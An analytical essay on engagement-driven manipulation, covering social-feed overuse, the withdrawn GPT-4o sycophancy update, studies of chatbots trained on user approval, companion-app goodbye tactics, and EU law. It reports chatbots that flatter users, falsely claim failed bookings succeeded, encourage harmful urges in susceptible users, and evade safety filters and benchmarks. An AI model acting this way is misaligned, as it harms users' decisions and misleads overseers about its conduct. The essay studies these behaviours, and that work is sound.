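A company that measures only how many minutes people spend on its platform can't tell wanted use from unwanted use. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that even a company that cared only about its users' welfare would have this problem. Their model divides each user into an impulsive self and a reflective one. If the impulsive self wants another post or video, the user continues without thinking. The reflective self can end the session only when the impulsive self doesn't want more. The reflective self also decides whether to visit the platform, and in the model the user's welfare is what the reflective self judges it to be.

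Suppose a user's reflective self wants ten videos on average. While her interest lasts, each video is worth 1.5 to her and takes up time she could have spent on something worth 1, so she gains 0.5 a video, or 5 in all. Once her interest has gone, another video is worth nothing to her but still takes up time worth 1. If *p* is the chance that a video leads her impulsive self to watch another, she watches an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) videos that she doesn't want. If *p* is 75 percent, she watches three extra videos on average, and her gain falls from 5 to 2.

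| Version of the feed | Videos she wants | Extra videos | Session length | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (*p* = 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Better videos (*p* = 0) | 13 | 0 | 13 | 6.5 |
| Harder to stop (*p* = 0.75) | 10 | 3 | 13 | 2 |
| Harder still (*p* = 0.83) | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |

In an A/B test that measured session length, the better videos and the ones that are harder to stop watching would tie at 13. The version in the last row would beat both, although she gets nothing out of it. If the company makes the videos any harder to stop watching, visiting becomes worse for her than staying away, and she stops coming. The company would see engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey". They prove that when a platform can change only how hard its content is to put down, the version with the longest sessions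 always leaves the user with a net value of zero.

She stops in time only because the model assumes she can foresee how a visit will go on average. People in the bonus experiment underestimated their future use. If she makes the same mistake, she may keep returning to a feed with a *p* of 0.9, where she watches nine extra videos and loses 4 on an average visit.

Content that is hard to put down isn't always bad for people. A good thriller appeals to both selves. In another of the model's examples, making content more compelling also makes it more valuable, so users gain from longer sessions up to a point and lose beyond it. Kleinberg and colleagues compare content that is good for users to salad and content that isn't to potato chips. A platform that promotes whatever people consume fastest will sometimes help them and sometimes not.

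The company could try to tell the two 13-video feeds apart by offering the time-limit tool to a random group of each feed's users. Users have a reason to restrict themselves if their feed is harder to stop, but not if it just has better videos. In their brief, Allcott and colleagues make much the same distinction between engaging features, which make people want to allow themselves more time in future, and addictive features, which people choosing in advance would rather not have. They call for more research on how to distinguish the two.

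### Students who would pay for everyone to leave

Perfect self-control wouldn't protect someone who stays on a platform only because everyone else is there. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 study of this problem with more than 1,000 American college students.

Bursztyn and colleagues first asked users how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else stayed. The average was $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. Users wanted less, $39 and $37, when asked to suppose that the researchers had made the same request of the other participating students at their university, since a platform is worth less with fewer people on it. The researchers then asked about deactivating the accounts of all participating students at once, including the user's own. On average, users were willing to pay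 $24 for this to happen on TikTok and $6 on Instagram. Sixty percent of the TikTok users and 46 percent of the Instagram users would have paid something.

These answers could have real consequences. A computer would draw an offer for a randomly selected student, who would receive it only if it was at least as much as they had asked for. A student who asked for too much could therefore miss out on a deal they would have liked.

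The first and last answers together show why the students stay on the platform. The table sets the value of a campus without the platform at zero and treats deactivating all participating students' accounts as if it produced such a campus.

| Situation of the average user | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the platform | $0 | $0 |
| Everyone uses it, including her | −$24 | −$6 |
| Everyone uses it except her | −$79 | −$53 |

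Once the others are on TikTok, joining them saves her $55. Most of that saving comes from not being left out, which wouldn't be a concern if the platform didn't exist. An economist who studied only her choice would still record the $55 as a benefit of TikTok. Among users who wanted the platforms gone, fear of missing out was the most common main reason for staying, given by 76 percent of those on Instagram and 40 percent of those on TikTok.

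Students might have answered this way because they dislike technology companies or misunderstood an unusual question. To check, the researchers repeated the procedure with navigation apps such as Google Maps. People wanted everyone to keep these apps, and only 5 percent said they would prefer a world without them. A general dislike of technology is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the result doesn't rule out a dislike of social media in particular.

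The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. Only 57 percent of the TikTok users and 46 percent of the Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably valued the platforms more. The mass deactivation would go ahead only if two-thirds of a university's students signed up, and participants put the chance of this at about 45 percent for Instagram. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) also reports answers to a simpler question, whether people would prefer to live in a world without the platform. Thirty-three percent of TikTok users said yes, compared with 60 percent who would have paid for a shutdown. For Instagram, 57 percent said yes, compared with 46 percent who would have paid. Which platform appears to trap more of its users therefore depends on the question asked.

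Time limits wouldn't reveal this kind of unwanted use. A trapped student may spend exactly as long on Instagram as she planned, and not want a tool that would cut her off from her friends. The two problems can also make each other worse. Allcott and colleagues note in their brief that if one person's overuse makes it harder for others to stay away, those others will use the platform more too, and form habits of their own.

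### From unwanted use to manipulation

Researchers can measure self-control problems, a form of bias, without knowing a company's intentions. The measurement also comes fairly close to Tarsney's endorsement test, since someone who sets a limit the day before is judging her own later choice. But, as with the surgeon's survival figures, the measurement doesn't show that anyone exploited the bias.

The bonus experiment couldn't show this because the researchers varied the payments and the tools but left the apps unchanged. They learned that people overuse Facebook, but not which of its features cause the overuse or why those features are there. One of their results suggests that people can overuse a product that nobody has optimized for engagement. Participants placed the greatest restrictions on Facebook, but web browsers came second, ahead of YouTube and Instagram. Some of that browsing presumably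 took place on sites that companies optimize for engagement, but people can also stay up late reading an online encyclopedia that isn't optimized that way.

Applying the explanatory condition would require varying a feature and finding out which of the added minutes people wanted. Suppose autoplay adds ten minutes a day to the average user's viewing, and users who can set limits in advance cut eight of them. Most of the gain would then come from lapses, much as most of the extra coffee subscriptions came from confusion. If the company kept autoplay because of the ten minutes, those lapses were part of the reason. Plaintiffs who sue over addictive design need similar evidence to connect a particular feature to the harm.

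The collective trap looks more like pressure than trickery. The student knows why she stays, and her reason is a good one given what everyone else is doing. Bursztyn and colleagues point out in their 2026 brief that a company can raise demand by making life worse for people who stay away. They mention that TikTok hides comments from people without an account and that X doesn't show them full threads. The notification telling people that their friends are out tonight could win an A/B test for the same reason. That would be a plausible case of manipulation through pressure, but the experiment didn't test any such feature. A trap can form simply because a product is popular. In a separate survey by the same team, many consumers said they would rather live in a world without luxury goods, which impose a similar cost on people who don't own them. (Some members of the team have an interest in the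 subject, having founded a company that encourages people to take breaks from social media together.)

Regret is also imperfect evidence. As in the Twitter audit, participants may have given respectable answers, since many people disapprove of spending hours on a phone. Their willingness to give up money for the limits makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Carrera and colleagues showed in 2021 that people sometimes accept commitment devices by mistake or to please an experimenter. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept the limits for weeks, and that those who valued the limits most also tended to report more signs of addiction.

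That is good evidence that people weren't just being polite or careless, but it doesn't rule out sincere shame. Consider a man who enjoys an hour of videos every evening but believes that a serious person would be reading. He might set a limit, keep it for twelve weeks and pay for it because of what he thinks other people expect of him. His wish to cut down is real, and it passes the endorsement test if he still holds it after thinking it over. But it may be better evidence of his friends' opinions than of the app's design. Researchers could test for this by telling a random group how much time their peers spend on the same apps. If people lose interest in the limits after learning that their use is ordinary, part of the demand for limits came from a fear of being unusual.

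The person who sets the limit can also be mistaken. Someone planning her week on a Sunday may underestimate how tired she will be on Thursday, when an hour of silly videos is what she needs. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones, and Allcott and colleagues make the same assumption when they count all use above the planned amount as a loss. This is reasonable for people who lie awake scrolling and hate it, but neither the model nor the experiment shows that the earlier judgment is always better.

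Counting unwanted minutes also misses influence that works quickly. Alice may have spent only ten minutes on Sharely before she clicked on the advertisement, less than almost any limit she would have set. She then spent the time she had meant for French at a concert, which her screen time records would not show.

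## Chatbots trained on user approval

Sharely influenced Alice through the order in which it showed her other people's photos, so an investigator has to guess what she made of them. A chatbot influences people mainly through what it writes, and they often write back, so a single transcript can show both the influence and some of its effect. Companies also train chatbots partly on approval, such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. A thumbs-up is closer to a stated preference than a click is, but people usually give it before they find out whether the advice was good.

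A reply that gets a thumbs-up has pleased the user. It may also have persuaded them, in the broad sense of changing what they believe or plan to do, whether or not it gave them good reasons. Calling the reply manipulative requires further evidence, and the explanatory condition and Tarsney's endorsement test require different kinds.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model available through ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a case from Bloomberg in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided the behavior was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night,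 and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Researchers call this behavior sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, and adds that a model may win approval by exploiting quirks in the people who rate it instead of improving its answers.

In the first of two explanations, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training in more detail. OpenAI takes a model already trained on a large body of data, trains it further on examples of ideal answers, and then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These signals reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape the model's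 behavior.

The April update combined changes involving fresher data, ChatGPT's memory of users, and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It thinks the ratings probably made the shift worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In its first explanation, OpenAI treated such ratings as a normal part of training, so the update apparently added a new reward based on ratings rather than introducing their use.

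This is a company's early assessment of its own mistake, and neither explanation includes an experiment that separated the causes. OpenAI could have trained the same model again without the new reward and checked whether the flattery disappeared.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update's behavior generally looked good, but none of its pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, didn't name sycophancy as a problem, although some worried about the change in tone and some felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable test results and released the update. A week later it wrote that "this was the wrong call".

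The A/B test was unlikely to catch the sycophancy. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. A model that has learned to win approval should do well on all of these, so the test partly measured what the training had already rewarded. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block a release over this kind of behavior even when the A/B results look good.

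The incident is good evidence that the model pleased people. OpenAI wrote that the model also fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. This may well have changed what some users did, but the company published no measure of it. We also don't know why the flattering answers earned approval. Some users may have accepted bad advice because it came with praise, while others may have enjoyed the praise and ignored the advice. Only the first group would help satisfy the explanatory condition. It seems clear that nobody planned the flattery, since OpenAI's principles for its models explicitly discouraged it.

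### Learning whom to manipulate

Some months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how far training on approval could change a chatbot's behavior. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training, and used other language models to play its users. In each round, the chatbot talked to the simulated users and received thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and the researchers trained it on those ratings before the next round. They did this in four kinds of situation.

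| Situation | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs | Support for acting on the urge | Encourage the user |
| A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Not mentioning the error | Claim that the booking had worked, or put the user off the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Advice that led the user to try it and have a good time | Leave out the dangers |
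| A user's political question reveals their opinion | Agreement | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The therapy and political users already had a desire or belief, so the chatbot mostly learned an extreme way of pleasing them. With the undecided smoker, however, it learned to change a decision by withholding relevant facts, which would count as manipulation on most accounts. The researchers concede that this situation is unrealistic, because the simulated users enjoyed themselves whenever they took the harmful option.

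At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behavior. In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then reduced the share who did so to as little as 2 percent. These users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent and preferred sound advice. The chatbot learned to encourage the harmful urges of the 2 percent and give everyone else appropriate advice. It could still tell the two groups apart when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

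An example with invented numbers shows how training can find such a small group. Suppose 20 of a company's 1,000 users are susceptible. Sound advice gets a thumbs-up from 40 percent of the susceptible users and 80 percent of the others. Encouragement gets a thumbs-up from 90 percent of the susceptible users and 10 percent of the others.

| Strategy | Thumbs-up from 980 others | Thumbs-up from 20 susceptible users | Total |
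|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 784 | 8 | 792 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 98 | 18 | 116 |
| Encouragement for susceptible users only | 784 | 18 | 802 |

The last strategy earns the most approval, so training will tend to produce it if the chatbot can recognize the 20 users. The company would see approval rise by about 1 percent and might reasonably think the chatbot had improved slightly.

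Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. The first mixed ordinary safety training into every round. This made little difference in the therapy setting, even when safety examples made up three quarters of the data. The second used another language model to read the conversations and remove harmful ones before the chatbot could learn from them. They tried four versions of this filter, which often reduced the harm, but none was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned instead to talk users out of traveling, which is harder to detect. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained.

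Standard tests also missed the behavior. On benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, the trained chatbots often scored about the same as the original model, and the one that targeted 2 percent of therapy users showed no difference. This was probably because the benchmark questions lacked the cues that set off the behavior. Safety training improved a chatbot's scores on these tests, but the chatbot remained harmful in the therapy setting. A language model asked to judge the conversations directly could detect openly harmful replies but was less reliable at detecting subtle steering. An outsider couldn't easily use this method, because it requires conversations like those used in training.

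The researchers also had one of the trained chatbots write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, and only rarely gave an openly harmful motive. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at a reply, but an investigator who treated it as evidence of intention would usually have concluded that the chatbot meant to help the user.

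This evidence is strong for the explanatory condition. In most of the settings, the original model almost never behaved this way until such behavior earned approval. But as in the simulated recommender, the researchers built in the incentive, and the users were programs. The study shows that training can produce manipulative replies if some users reward them, but not how many real people would reward them or whether the replies would work on real people.

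Llama-3-8B is now a very old model. Williams and colleagues saw the same pattern in Google's larger Gemma-2 models, which are also old. As evidence about people, they cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people who rated their answers to factual and coding questions. Later studies have examined people who ask chatbots for personal advice, where it is harder to say which answer is correct.

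### Advice that takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. The models included GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. One set of questions consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every post, but the models took the writer's side in 51 percent of cases on average.

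The models also endorsed harmful actions, such as faking a supervisor's signature, in 47 percent of the replies that took a clear position. A typical model took a clear position on only about 1,400 of the 6,560 statements, so it explicitly endorsed roughly a tenth of the whole set.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States to test how such replies affect people. About two thirds of the participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read a single reply. The other 800 recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to endorse what the participant had done and another to disapprove.

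After the live chats, people who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how much they were in the right. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The imagined conflicts produced larger effects. When participants wrote a message to the other person, 50 percent of those who had received flattering replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of the rest.

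These results show that the flattery persuaded participants as well as pleasing them. Participants rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the flattering chatbot more, and were 13 percent more inclined to return to it, so a company that optimized for any of these would have a reason to keep the flattery.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the experiments had no neutral condition. When the researchers tried neutral replies, people often read them as approval. Part of the difference could come from the critical chatbot making people more apologetic than they would have been without advice. In the live chats, nobody else had judged the conflicts, so some of the people who became surer they were right may have been right.

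The flattering replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view, which is one clue that their influence was manipulative. Leaving this out resembles trickery that fixes someone's attention on the wrong things. Participants often described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair. People who believed that a reply came from an AI trusted it less than people who believed a human had written it, but it affected their judgment just as much.

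To apply Tarsney's endorsement test, the researchers would have had to go back to participants who had since heard the other side. The experiments also don't show why commercial chatbots flatter people, since the researchers created the flattering version themselves. Cheng and colleagues think companies have probably contributed to the flattery by training chatbots for immediate satisfaction.

### Replies to a goodbye

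Companion apps offer chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. Many earn money from advertisements, subscriptions or in-app purchases, so they profit when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving.

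In five of the apps, 37 percent of the replies used at least one of six tactics that the researchers classed as emotional manipulation. The companion might say that the user was leaving too soon, claim that it would suffer alone, or hint that it had more to share. The rate ranged from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which is marketed as a wellness companion, used none of these tactics.

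De Freitas and colleagues take the contrast with Flourish as evidence that an app's behavior depends on whether its designers want to improve wellbeing or keep users. The contrast is suggestive, but it rests on a single app that differs from the others in several ways. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and Character.ai advertises that users create its characters. A boyfriend character may beg the user to stay because the person who wrote him wanted him to be possessive. The underlying model may also have learned clinging farewells from fiction, or a company may have trained it on how long people stay. We can't tell which of these happened from the replies without also seeing the companies' instructions and training records.

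The effect of the replies is much clearer. In one experiment, 1,161 people talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and said goodbye, then received either a neutral reply or one of five modeled on the apps' tactics. They were free to leave at that point. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Wish to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
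|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Wants to say one more thing | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm and refuses to let them go | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says that it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people chatting longer than the neutral goodbye did, but enjoyment didn't explain the extra time. Hinting at one more thing worked by making people curious, and anger helped explain the extra messages after every tactic. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three quarters of them the user repeated that they wanted to leave. Many people were also just being polite. One reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough". A company that counts messages would record both the polite replies and the complaints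 as engagement.

The most effective tactic, hinting at one more thing, was also one of the least risky for the company, much like the mild dark patterns that Luguri and Strahilevitz tested. People rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it didn't make them more likely to want to quit the app.

"Manipulation" is a reasonable word for much of this. A chatbot that pleads loneliness pressures someone who has already decided to go, and one that holds back a remark to keep them there gives them little reason to stay. But participants stayed at most about a minute and a half longer, and nobody asked them whether they regretted it. The experiments also don't show that any app's replies exist because they keep people talking, which the explanatory condition would require.

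### From test prompts to real conversations

Comparing many models takes less work with a benchmark. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts meant to draw out six kinds of behavior, called dark patterns. These include favoring the developer's own products, pretending to be a friend, and changing the meaning of a text while summarizing it. Three language models judged the answers of 14 models and found the targeted behavior in 48 percent of the answers on average. The rates ranged from 30 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. All the tested models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

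The average also combines six very different categories. One of them, willingness to produce harmful content such as advice on committing a crime, needn't involve manipulating the user. A benchmark of answers can't show what developers intended, though Kran and colleagues conclude that some models are "explicitly designed" to favor their developers' products. Sycophancy was the rarest category, at 13 percent. The version of GPT-4o they tested, which predated the withdrawn update, scored 16 percent. Cheng and colleagues found far more flattery because they counted any clear endorsement of the user's behavior, while *DarkBench* measures dishonesty that reinforces the user's opinions.

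Each *DarkBench* prompt gets one answer, with no history of earlier conversations. A chatbot that treated only a few susceptible people badly could easily pass, so it is useful to look at what chatbots write to actual users.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude over about a week in December 2025. The team, which included Anthropic staff, looked for what it calls situational disempowerment, which occurs to the extent that an AI system gives people false beliefs, leads them to value judgments that aren't really their own, or gets them to act against their values. Since a transcript rarely reveals someone's values, the team mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Confirming a delusion or deciding for someone whether to leave their partner would count, for example.

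Claude models read and sorted the conversations to protect privacy. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. In a check, over 95 percent of the larger model's ratings were within one step of a human's, which is a loose standard on a scale with only four steps. The team warns against treating its figures as precise.

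Severe potential for false beliefs, the most common of the severe problems, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of these. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8 percent) than about software (under 1 percent).

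The potential for false beliefs came more often from agreement with what users already believed than from invented facts. In some long conversations, Claude agreed that family members or intelligence agencies were stalking the user, or that the user was a prophet. Users typically asked for this confirmation and then built on it. Agreement that begins by pleasing users can become persuasion when each confirmation makes them more certain.

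The team also found signs of actual effects. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or canceled subscriptions because of them. In another 0.018 percent, users appeared to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me". Both figures could be too low, because people don't always return to tell a chatbot how things turned out. They also lack a baseline, since a friend might have encouraged the same false beliefs or suggested an equally regrettable message.

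About 60 percent of these conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has since released newer models, whose rates may differ. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say whether this was due to new models, more personal conversations or a change in who leaves ratings. They published their prompts, so other companies could run the same analysis on their own chatbots.

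The more than 500,000 rated conversations also show what a company might teach a model by training it on approval. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did conversations in which users had visibly adopted false beliefs. Approval was below average when users seemed to have acted or judged against their own values, probably because many had come to regret it. A company can therefore use ratings to detect influence that users notice and dislike, but not false beliefs that they still hold.

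Instead of training directly on such ratings, a company can use a preference model, which is software that learns to predict which answers people prefer and supplies rewards during training. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies and generated 32 replies to each. Choosing the replies that the preference model scored highest neither raised nor lowered the rate of disempowering replies by much. The prompts were artificial and the grading was inconsistent, so this is only modest evidence that a preference model can avoid amplifying users' preference for agreement. The result is compatible with OpenAI's belief that another reward signal had limited sycophancy. But because this preference model did little to reduce disempowering replies, a company would have to train against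 them separately.

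## European and American law on manipulative effects without proof of purpose

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have planned the flattery in ChatGPT's April 2025 update, so a law against deliberate manipulation probably wouldn't have applied to it. Some laws don't require intent. The European Union prohibits certain designs because of how they affect people's decisions, and it requires the largest platforms to look for harm their designs may cause. American consumer law often doesn't require intent either, and a jury can find a company negligent for failing to guard against a harm it should have foreseen. But several of these laws concern damage to health or false statements, so a company can break them without manipulating anyone.

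### Interfaces that distort decisions

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to online platforms, which are services that publish their users' material, such as social networks and marketplaces. It bars them from designing, organizing or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or that otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The act doesn't define "manipulates", but Recital 67, in the preamble, describes dark patterns as practices that distort or impair people's choices "either on purpose or in effect". Recitals aren't binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

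A regulator could therefore rely on an experiment like the one Nouwens and colleagues ran on consent notices, which showed that people choose differently when only the design changes. Article 25 doesn't separately require proof that anyone was worse off.

Article 25's main weakness is its scope. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that the article excludes practices covered by data protection law or by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's general law on how businesses treat consumers. A consent notice with a hidden "reject" button, for example, falls under data protection law. Article 25 also doesn't cover the coffee shop with the pre-ticked subscription, because the shop isn't an online platform. The directive does cover the shop, and its test also depends on how a practice affects consumers' decisions.

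Article 25 may not cover much of what a feed does either. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that lawyers now interpret the directive so that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision". On that reading, the directive already applies to a feed that gets consumers to keep scrolling, which leaves less for Article 25 to cover. It is also uncertain whether the order of posts is part of an "interface". The DSA's definition includes any software and is broad enough to cover Sharely's ranking, but the examples in recital 67 are mostly about choices on a screen, such as a service that is harder to cancel than to join.

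### Four elements in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) bans a few uses of AI outright. The ban in Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, has four elements.

| Element | What the article requires | Evidence that could satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | A subliminal technique, or a purposefully manipulative or deceptive one | Transcripts and designs; whether the behavior disappears when the system's reward changes |
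| Objective or effect | Material distortion of people's behavior, as either the aim or the result | Company documents for the aim; a randomized comparison for the result |
| Impaired decision | An appreciably weaker ability to make an informed decision, leading to a decision the person would not otherwise have made | What people knew when they decided, and what a comparison group chose |
| Harm | Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Money lost, medical records or follow-up interviews; earlier research on the same risk |

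The word "purposefully" seems to bring back the requirement of intent. But the article covers effects as well as objectives, which is hard to explain if a company must intend to manipulate. The Commission's broader reading, in its guidelines of February 2025, includes techniques that objectively aim to undermine people's autonomy. The Commission also recognizes that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or from rewards based on human feedback, without anyone intending it. Under the act's preamble, the company need not have intended significant harm. The guidelines don't bind the courts, so a company could still argue that a technique nobody chose is not purposeful.

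Suppose a company released one of the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on approval, which encouraged a few gullible users to act on harmful urges. Their comparison with the original model would be good evidence that the training produced the technique, but little evidence for the other elements, because the users in the study were programs. A regulator would need to show that real people did things they would not otherwise have done. Harm might be easier to establish, since the article requires only that harm be reasonably likely, and the dangers of taking drugs are well known.

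Alice's case would not meet the ban's harm requirement, because two concert tickets are not a significant loss, even if Sharely's network deliberately or accidentally met every other element. A companion app that keeps someone talking for an extra minute and a half would not meet it either. The ban therefore leaves out a good deal of influence that philosophers would call manipulation. It is deliberately this narrow because it makes the conduct it covers illegal everywhere in the EU.

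Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, accepts that the act covers significant harm that accumulates over time, but doubts that this will help much with chatbots used for therapy. A chatbot might reinforce someone's low mood over months of conversations that each look insignificant, and telling users that they are talking to an AI wouldn't prevent it. Part of the difficulty is proving that the chatbot caused the harm. A regulator would have to compare the user's decline with what would have happened without the chatbot, and people who are getting worse may also talk to a chatbot more.

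### The Commission's cases against TikTok and Meta

The European Commission's 2026 cases on feeds avoid most of these questions because they rest on other parts of the DSA. In Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026), Eva Lievens, Vita Shala and Valerie Verdoodt identify Articles 34 and 35 as the likely legal basis, and think Article 28, on the safety of minors, is also relevant. Article 34 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess, every year, the systemic risks from the design, functioning or use of their services. These risks include "actual or foreseeable" negative effects on public health, minors and people's fundamental rights, as well as serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing. Article 35 requires the platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce these risks.

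On February 6, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok was in breach, citing four features: infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalized recommender system (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission says these features keep rewarding users with new content and put their brains into "autopilot mode". It accuses TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. It also says TikTok's time management tools are too easy to dismiss.

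On July 10, the European Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Meta (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). It cited the same four features and again mentioned minors' use at night. It said the time limits on Instagram and Facebook are easy to dismiss, including those Meta turns on by default for teenagers, and that parental controls work only if parents have the skill and time to understand them. The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks, and make its recommender less oriented toward engagement.

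In both cases, the Commission relied on the company's risk assessments, internal data and documents, along with published research and interviews with experts, including some on behavioral addiction. That is more than most outside researchers have had. But neither press release names a study or reports an experiment on any of the four features, so readers can't judge the strength of the evidence from the announcements alone.

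TikTok called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction" of its platform and promised to challenge them. Both companies have the right to inspect the Commission's files and reply before it decides. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine each company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

### Addictive design is not the same as manipulation

Under Article 34, the Commission can find a breach if a platform failed to assess a foreseeable risk properly, even if the risk turns out to be small. It doesn't have to prove that a feed bypasses people's reason, as putting them on "autopilot" seems to do, or that any user made a worse decision. A platform could also assess the risk of compulsive use perfectly and still manipulate people in a few seconds, for example with an advertisement like the one that reached Alice.

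The signs of compulsive use are ambiguous too. A teenager on TikTok at one in the morning may be unable to stop, or may be talking to a friend. Allcott and colleagues dealt with this by letting people limit their own future use. A platform could do the same with a random sample of its users, and the results would also show whether its time management tools work.

Another part of the Meta investigation comes closer to manipulation. The Commission is still examining whether the recommenders on Facebook and Instagram create "rabbit holes" that may exploit minors' vulnerabilities and inexperience. To show exploitation that meets the explanatory condition, the Commission would need evidence that the recommenders select certain material partly because inexperienced users respond badly to it.

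### Whether the platforms had fair warning

In *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Julian Morgan agrees that compulsive design is a serious harm but thinks the findings may not survive in court. Authorities may punish a company only under a rule clear enough for the company to have known what was required. Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA never mention infinite scroll, autoplay or engagement, and the DSA doesn't define addictive design. It takes several steps to get from a duty to reduce systemic risks to a duty to switch off autoplay, and the platforms can argue they couldn't have foreseen those steps.

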